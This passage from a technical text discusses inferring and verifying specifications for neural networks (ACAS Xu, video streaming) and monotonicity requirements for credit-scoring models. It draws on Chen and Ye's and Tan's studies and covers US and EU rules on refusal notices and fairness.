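Gopinath and colleagues applied the faster method to one of the ACAS Xu networks. Of 384,221 sample inputs, 109,417 followed a single pattern in the fifth layer that led to "clear of conflict". They proved a tightened version of this rule within five minutes. Under another inferred rule, the network outputs "clear of conflict" at any combination of speeds when the other aircraft is about nine miles directly behind and flying in nearly the opposite direction. Domain experts confirmed that this rule was valid and new to them. It makes sense because the aircraft are flying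 apart.

The experts' judgment matters because the proof, like those about patterns for handwritten digits, shows only what the model does. From the decision tree fitted to the student records, the same approach could infer "anyone with an income under 12,000, no debt and no late payments gets a loan". A verifier would prove this rule even though it describes the branch that breaks the income rule. A loan officer reading it might notice the fault. Inferred properties are therefore useful for an expert to review, but they are not evidence that the model is correct.

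They can also speed up the proof of a requirement that comes from elsewhere. Gopinath and colleagues proved that all inputs in a given region follow a certain pattern and that the pattern guarantees the required advisory. This took 7 minutes, compared with 31 for a direct proof. The argument is not circular, because the pattern is only a step in it.

Later tools extend the idea. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) infers rules from the units' values as well as their on-off states, and uses the rules for explanation, repair and run-time monitoring. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) derives conditions on the input data from a trained network, and uses them to help decide whether to trust the network's prediction for a new case. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications directly from data, to avoid the labour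 and errors of writing them by hand. These specifications don't depend on the model under test, but they still depend on the records, and the student records would support the same faulty rule.

A partial remedy is to take the specification from a trusted program that does the same job. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that choose the quality of streamed video, a task hand-written algorithms have performed for years. Its tool, SpecTRA, divides the inputs into cells and keeps those where two older algorithms, taken together, rule out at least one of the six quality levels. It then merges neighbouring cells into boxes. One resulting rule allows only the two lowest levels when four to five seconds of video are buffered and recent downloads have been slow.

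On test data, the preconditions of these rules covered 96% of the decisions of one older algorithm and 59% of the other's. The hand-written specifications from the 2023 verification competition covered none. The second algorithm broke the generated rules in 13% of the cases they covered, even though its own behaviour had helped to define them. Merging cells into boxes can extend a rule to inputs where it doesn't fit, so a network that breaks a rule may still be right. Chaudhary and colleagues present the rules as guidance, because a network that copied the old algorithms everywhere could never improve on them.

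## Credit scoring: requirements in a deployed decision system

When a bank promises that a lower income will never turn a refusal into an approval, that requirement applies to the whole system that processes the application. Besides the model, the system includes programs that calculate the model's inputs, apply fixed rules and compare its score with a cut-off. Any of these programs can violate the requirement even if the model satisfies it.

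### From application to notice

A consumer loan in the United States typically goes through these steps:

1. The applicant states an income and an amount, and the bank obtains a credit report with past payments.
2. A program turns these records into the model's inputs, such as the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late.
3. Fixed rules refuse some applications outright, for example those from minors.
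4. The model calculates a score for the others.
5. The bank compares the score with a cut-off. It may send borderline cases to a loan officer.
6. If the bank refuses, it sends the applicant a notice about the reasons.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, mentions both automatic refusals and the review of borderline scores. A specification cannot guarantee the income rule for reviewed applications, because an officer could approve one borderline applicant and refuse another with a slightly higher income, whatever the model does. The specification below therefore covers automated decisions only.

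### A specification in eight clauses

Let i be the yearly income of applicant x, m the requested amount, and l₃₀, l₆₀ and l₉₀ the numbers of payments made 30–59, 60–89 and at least 90 days late. The score s(x) is higher for safer applicants. The bank grants a loan if no fixed rule forbids it and s(x) ≥ t, where the cut-off t is the same for everyone. For each factor j, the bank also keeps a reference value r_j, such as the median among approved applicants, and x[j := r_j] is applicant x with their value of j replaced by r_j.

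| Clause | Specification |
|---|---|
| Minors | if age < 18, refuse |
| Cap | if m > 5i, refuse |
| Income | if x′ differs from x only in having a lower income, s(x′) ≤ s(x) |
| Late payments | if x′ differs from x only in having more late payments of one length, s(x′) ≤ s(x) |
| Severity | s(l₃₀, l₆₀, l₉₀ + 1) ≤ s(l₃₀, l₆₀ + 1, l₉₀) ≤ s(l₃₀ + 1, l₆₀, l₉₀), all else equal |
| Automatic refusals | if a fixed rule refuses, the notice names the factor in that rule |
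| Direction of reasons | if the notice blames factor j for a low score, r_j is better than x_j and s(x[j := r_j]) > s(x) |
| Deadline | the notice goes out within 30 days of a complete application |

"No income, no loan" doesn't need a separate clause, because any loan amount is more than five times an income of zero. The severity clause applies strong pairwise monotonicity to three lengths of payment delay. "Better" means higher for income and lower for late payments.

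| Clause | Test | Proof | Building it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors, cap | try values around each limit | from a few lines of code | a filter before the model |
| Income, late payments | change one input and rerun the model | two copies of the model, or one tree at a time | monotone constraints |
| Severity | compare two histories | two copies of the model | constraints on cumulative counts |
| Automatic refusals | replay refused applications | from the code that writes the notice | let the rule that refuses also write the reason |
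| Direction of reasons | rerun the model with the reference value | partly from monotonicity | choose reasons by this comparison |
| Deadline | search the records for late notices | not from the model | automatic sending, with an alarm for failures |

The bank can build in the severity clause by extending the earlier recoding of late payments to three cumulative counts (at least 30, 60 and 90 days late) and requiring that the score never rise when any of these counts increases. This also guarantees the late-payments clause.

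These two fixed rules don't break the income rule, though other fixed rules could. Suppose the bank refuses x, and x′ differs only in having a lower income. If x is a minor, so is x′. If the cap excludes x, then m > 5i > 5i′, so it also excludes x′. If x scored below the cut-off, the income clause ensures that x′ does too. The bank refuses x′ in every case, so the whole automated path satisfies the income rule. As with other linked inputs, a test that changes income has to recompute any ratio that depends on it.

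### What it costs to rank late payments correctly

Two studies by Dangxing Chen and Weicheng Ye measured how often networks violate the severity clause and the trade-offs of a remedy. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) used data on 120,969 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 7 percent of whom had defaulted. Its basic design was a neural additive model, which trains a small network for each input and adds up the results, so analysts can plot each input's effect as a curve.

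The plots showed that the additive model treated delays of 30–59 days as worse than delays of 60–89 days. A borrower who had missed the first month could therefore improve their score by waiting another month before paying. Chen and Ye removed this violation by adding penalties during training. Their program calculates the slopes of the curves at evenly spaced points and penalises any slope with the wrong sign. It also penalises the model wherever the curve for a shorter delay is steeper than the curve for a longer one. It then increases the weight of the penalties and retrains until no violations remain at these points.

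This enforces only the weak version of pairwise monotonicity. In their 2023 paper, Chen and Ye showed what it misses. The penalised model gave these contributions to the predicted risk:

| Number of delays | 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one delay of each length has a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the shortest delay becomes a second 60-day delay, the total falls to 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so this borrower too gains by paying later. The total falls because a second delay of the same length adds much less than a first delay of another length.

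An additive model can't avoid this when the effect of further delays levels off, so Chen and Ye fed the three counts into one joint network and kept separate networks for the other inputs. They again trained with penalties, now for violations of the strong version. The joint model gives 3.1 for one delay of each length and 3.2 after the extra month.

| Model | AUC, 2022 | AUC, 2023 | Ranking of late payments |
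|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.9% | – | not reported |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.0% | 79.5% | not reported |
| Additive model | 80.0% | 79.8% | violates the weak version |
| Additive model with penalties | 80.0% | 80.0% | satisfies the weak version, violates the strong one |
| Joint network for late payments, with penalties | – | 80.2% | satisfies the strong version in the published values |

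The remedy did not measurably reduce performance, which agrees with the small losses Koklev found on the same dataset. Leaving out the borrower's age, which Chen and Ye did to avoid discrimination, had a larger effect, lowering the ordinary network's AUC from 81.1% to 80.0%. Results were similar for predicting reoffending. The penalised additive model rated a felony plus a misdemeanour as riskier than two felonies. The joint model reversed this ranking and had an AUC of 71.9%, compared with 71.7% for the penalised model.

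Chen and Ye note that nobody can yet certify all three kinds of monotonicity for such a model, because the penalties cover only selected points. But the clause on late payments is easy to prove. The other inputs enter through separate networks, so they cancel out when two borrowers differ only in their delays. If the bank caps each count at eight, as Chen and Ye did in 2022, there are only 9³ = 729 histories, and the bank can prove the clause by comparing them all.

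The joint model also barely meets part of the clause. The published values allow twelve comparisons between one more 60-day delay and one more 30-day delay, and in ten of them the two risks match to one decimal place. The clause requires only that the longer delay be at least as bad as the shorter one. A bank that wants a visible difference has to add a minimum gap to the clause.

Even a large model can learn a misleading pattern from data on late payments. Among 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders, the share who defaulted rose with the length of the most recent delay up to three months, then fell at four. Chen and Ye suspect that debt collectors had pressed the people furthest behind hard, or that people with bad records had already lost access to credit and were missing from the data. The unconstrained additive model learned similar dips. The constrained one had none and reached an AUC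 of 79.2% instead of 78.9%, but its curve for the most recent month was nearly flat for delays beyond two months. Chen and Ye consider that wrong too, though harmless if lenders already refuse credit after a two-month delay.

### Scores that follow a payment history

A count of late payments leaves out when they happened. Lenders often have a monthly series of balances or missed payments, and a monotonicity rule can require that raising any month's value x_t, with the other months fixed, never lowers the predicted risk. Many common summaries of the series break this rule, including the change in balance over a year. If a borrower's balance rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the increase is 1,000. If the earlier balance had been 1,500, the borrower would have owed more, but the increase would have been 500. A model that treats larger increases as riskier would therefore predict a lower risk for the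 history with more debt, even though it is monotone in the increase.

Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, describes a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time, with only two internal values:

e_t = α·e_{t−1} + g₁(x_t), with 0 < α < 1,
m_t = max(m_{t−1}, g₂(x_t)).

Here, e is a running total in which older months count less, and m records the worst month so far. The predicted risk after the last month, T, is F(e_T, m_T). Training chooses α and the functions g₁, g₂ and F, which are constrained to be non-decreasing.

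Two histories start from the same values of e and m, and the second is at least as high as the first in every month. If e and m are at least as high for the second history in one month, they are in the next month too, because multiplying by α, adding an amount that is at least as large and taking a maximum all preserve order. By induction, this holds in the final month, and F also preserves the order. For example, with α = 0.5 and g₁(x) = g₂(x) = x, the history 0, 3, 1 ends with e = 2.5 and m = 3. Changing the 3 to a 4 gives e = 3 and m = 4.

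Hand-made summaries can provide the same guarantee. A maximum or an average over past months never falls when a month's value rises, and gradient boosting with monotone constraints preserves this. Tan therefore argues that a bank that already has a monotone model needs to know what learning the summaries adds, which comparing a monotone network with an unconstrained one doesn't measure. In tests on artificial data, the network's output had rank correlations above 0.996 with many hand-made summaries, so it would add little to a model that already includes them. The correlations were lower for the longest unbroken run of high values (0.924) and for summaries of the early months alone (0.628).

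Tan's *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) tests the approach on data from 458,913 American Express customers. The learned features did not improve an unconstrained model with 188 inputs. That model's score moved the wrong way in 9 to 15 percent of cases when Tan raised a single input whose direction was clear from the training data. Keeping only the 87 inputs with a clear direction, and constraining all of them, removed these monotonicity violations but lowered the competition's performance measure by about 0.014 from 0.783.

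The largest gains came from mortgages. Tan used loans from the archive of Fannie Mae, a US company that buys mortgages from banks, to predict which would fall at least 90 days behind in the following two years. Tan trained the models on loans made in 2004 and 2005 and tested them on loans from 2007 to 2009, the years of the financial crisis. Basic learned features made no consistent difference. Tan then let the unemployment rate and house prices control how quickly the network forgets and how much weight it gives each month.

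This keeps the guarantee because one borrower's payments don't affect national unemployment. The guarantee would fail if the borrower's own data could speed up the forgetting. Suppose e is 10, and α is 0.9 after a month with x = 0 but 0.5 after a month with x = 1. The better month then gives 0.9 × 10 + 0 = 9, and the worse month gives 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6.

| Loans tested | Change in AUC from the economy-dependent features |
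|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, 2007–2009 | +0.015 to +0.021 |
| Freddie Mac, 2007–2009 | +0.006 to +0.013 |
| Fannie Mae, 2020–2021 | +0.004 to +0.005 |
| Freddie Mac, 2020–2021 | +0.001 to +0.002, not distinguishable from zero |

The ranges cover training runs with different random seeds. Freddie Mac is a similar company with separate loans, so its crisis results count as a replication, though of the same crisis. Giving the two economic series to the boosted trees as ordinary inputs lowered the AUC by 0.002, apparently because the trees had learned thresholds that suited only the boom.

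If a lender had approved the safest 80 percent of the Fannie Mae crisis loans, using the new features would have avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 approvals. At an approval rate of 90 percent, the benefit was no longer certain. The practical value is smaller than these figures suggest, partly because the model scored loans that were already a year old rather than new applications. Tan's tests also indicate that the gain comes from comparing loans made in different years, while a bank mostly chooses among people who apply at about the same time.

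The complete mortgage models are not provably monotone, either. The learned features are, but the hand-made ones include an unconstrained measure of volatility, which falls when the value for an unusually low month is raised. A bank that wanted the guarantee for the whole score would have to remove that feature and measure the gain again.

### Monotone models in commercial use

Tan calls boosting with monotone constraints the de facto standard in credit modelling, but according to the companion paper, simple logistic scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending. These scorecards are easy to make monotone because each range of an input has a fixed number of points, and an analyst can check that the points rise from one range to the next.

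Patents provide more direct evidence of commercial interest. Tan cites a 2024 patent by Boardman and Huang, owned by a credit bureau, for recurrent networks whose constrained weights make them monotone. An Equifax patent, *Optimizing Neural Networks for Risk Assessment*, describes adjusting a network repeatedly until each input has a monotone effect on the predicted risk, then using it to produce reasons for refusals. A patent shows that a company considered a method worth protecting, but not that the method is used to score real applicants or that a deployed model satisfies the monotonicity rule for all inputs.

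### What bank supervisors ask for

Researchers often present monotonicity as a regulatory requirement. Chen and Ye wrote in 2022 that regulators would hardly accept a model without it. Tan says SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, turned monotonicity from a preference into a requirement. But the companion paper calls the strict form, which applies to every month's value, "not a regulatory mandate".

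On 17 April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text does not mention monotonicity. It describes sound practice in general terms, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI. It is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

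Validators can consider monotonicity when they assess conceptual soundness, one of the three parts of validation in the guidance. This part reviews the model's design and assumptions, and a proof of the income clause would be good evidence. Another part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened, and by itself it could favour the wrong model. On the Taiwanese data, a model that reproduced the dip at four months would match the recorded outcomes better at that point than one that obeyed the rule.

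The guidance doesn't count simple rule-based software as a model, so the minors and cap clauses may fall outside the bank's model validation and need a separate check. When a bank buys a score, the seller may keep the code secret. The bank can then test the income clause if the seller agrees to score invented applicants, but it can't prove on its own that the clause holds.

The guidance may not stay the main reference for AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that it would request information on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. In November, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised the OCC's AI framework for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's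 *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### The duty to give reasons

The clauses on notices have a firmer legal basis. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific reasons or tell the applicant they have a right to receive them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that Congress wanted people to learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently or already had too much debt.

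Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons must be the main factors that the system actually scored. More than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, the lender must name the factor in that rule. One accepted way to choose reasons compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. Here is an invented example:

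| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Late payments | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Requested amount | 18 | 17 | none |

In the notice, the lender would give income and late payments as the reasons. It can write just "income", because it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must disclose a factor even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car. Regulation B therefore does not require monotonicity. A model that sometimes penalises higher incomes can comply, as long as the lender lists income whenever it was a main reason.

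However, such a notice can mislead. The two-tree loan model from earlier refuses an applicant with an income of 15,000, little debt and no late payments. The stated reason is income, so the applicant will conclude that they earn too little. A raise to 25,000 would not help them, but they would have received the loan with an income of 11,000.

Monotonicity rules this out. In the points example, a shortfall for income means that at least one person who just passed got more points for income than the applicant. If the points never fall as income rises, that person must earn more than the applicant, who can therefore safely read "income" as "income too low". For a score that doesn't divide into points, the bank can replace the applicant's values with the reference values, one factor at a time. If a monotone score rises when r_j replaces the applicant's income, r_j must be higher than that income.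 The direction clause therefore holds as long as the bank names only factors for which the replacement raises the score.

This doesn't ensure that the advice is useful. The curve may be flat near the applicant's current values, as in the Taiwanese model, where shortening a delay from four months to three would hardly change the score. The severity clause also matters here, because if a notice lists late payments but the score improves with a longer delay, a borrower who responds by paying sooner can end up with a worse score.

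The duty to give reasons for refusing credit is still in force, although related guidance and regulations have changed. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but the circular only explained the rule, which still applies. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, reports that the CFPB made large changes to Regulation B in April 2026 but left the section on notices untouched. Some states go further. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show applicants all the data behind a refusal, and let them correct mistakes.

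### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, providers of these systems will have to meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Like the American guidance, the Act leaves the choice of specific rules to the provider. It does not require monotonicity.

The right to an explanation already applies under EU data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed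 the result could be sufficient.

A monotone score makes that kind of explanation short. With the other inputs fixed, the bank grants the loan at every income above some threshold and at none below it, so the explanation only has to give that threshold, unless no income would be enough. An explanation of the two-tree model has to give two ranges, "under 12,000 or at least 30,000", and one for an irregular score could need many more.

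### Why a monotone score can still be unfair

Chen and Ye describe monotonicity as a form of fairness, because people who behave better should not get worse scores. This requirement differs from equal treatment of groups, and neither guarantees the other.

Suppose a score depends only on how long applicants have held their current job, and the bank requires three years. The score is monotone and its reasons are coherent. But if one ethnic group mostly works on two-year contracts and repays just as reliably as everyone else, the bank will refuse most of its members because job tenure acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Making the score monotone in more inputs would not help. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A monotonicity rule also doesn't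 restrict inputs that have no required direction. If the score includes a postcode, two otherwise identical applicants from different districts can get different decisions even when all eight clauses hold.

The bank therefore needs separate fairness clauses, and US law now gives less guidance on what they should require. Until July 2026, a lending practice could violate Regulation B because of its effect on a protected group, even if the practice looked neutral and the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB's April changes removed this test, so a claim under the regulation now requires intent. NCLC notes that claims based on effects remain possible for housing loans under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws.

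The change may not last, since a fair-housing organisation has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another challenge on 29 October 2026. Rouzer wrote the report for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. A bank that lends in several states may have to keep measuring approval rates by group whatever the courts decide.
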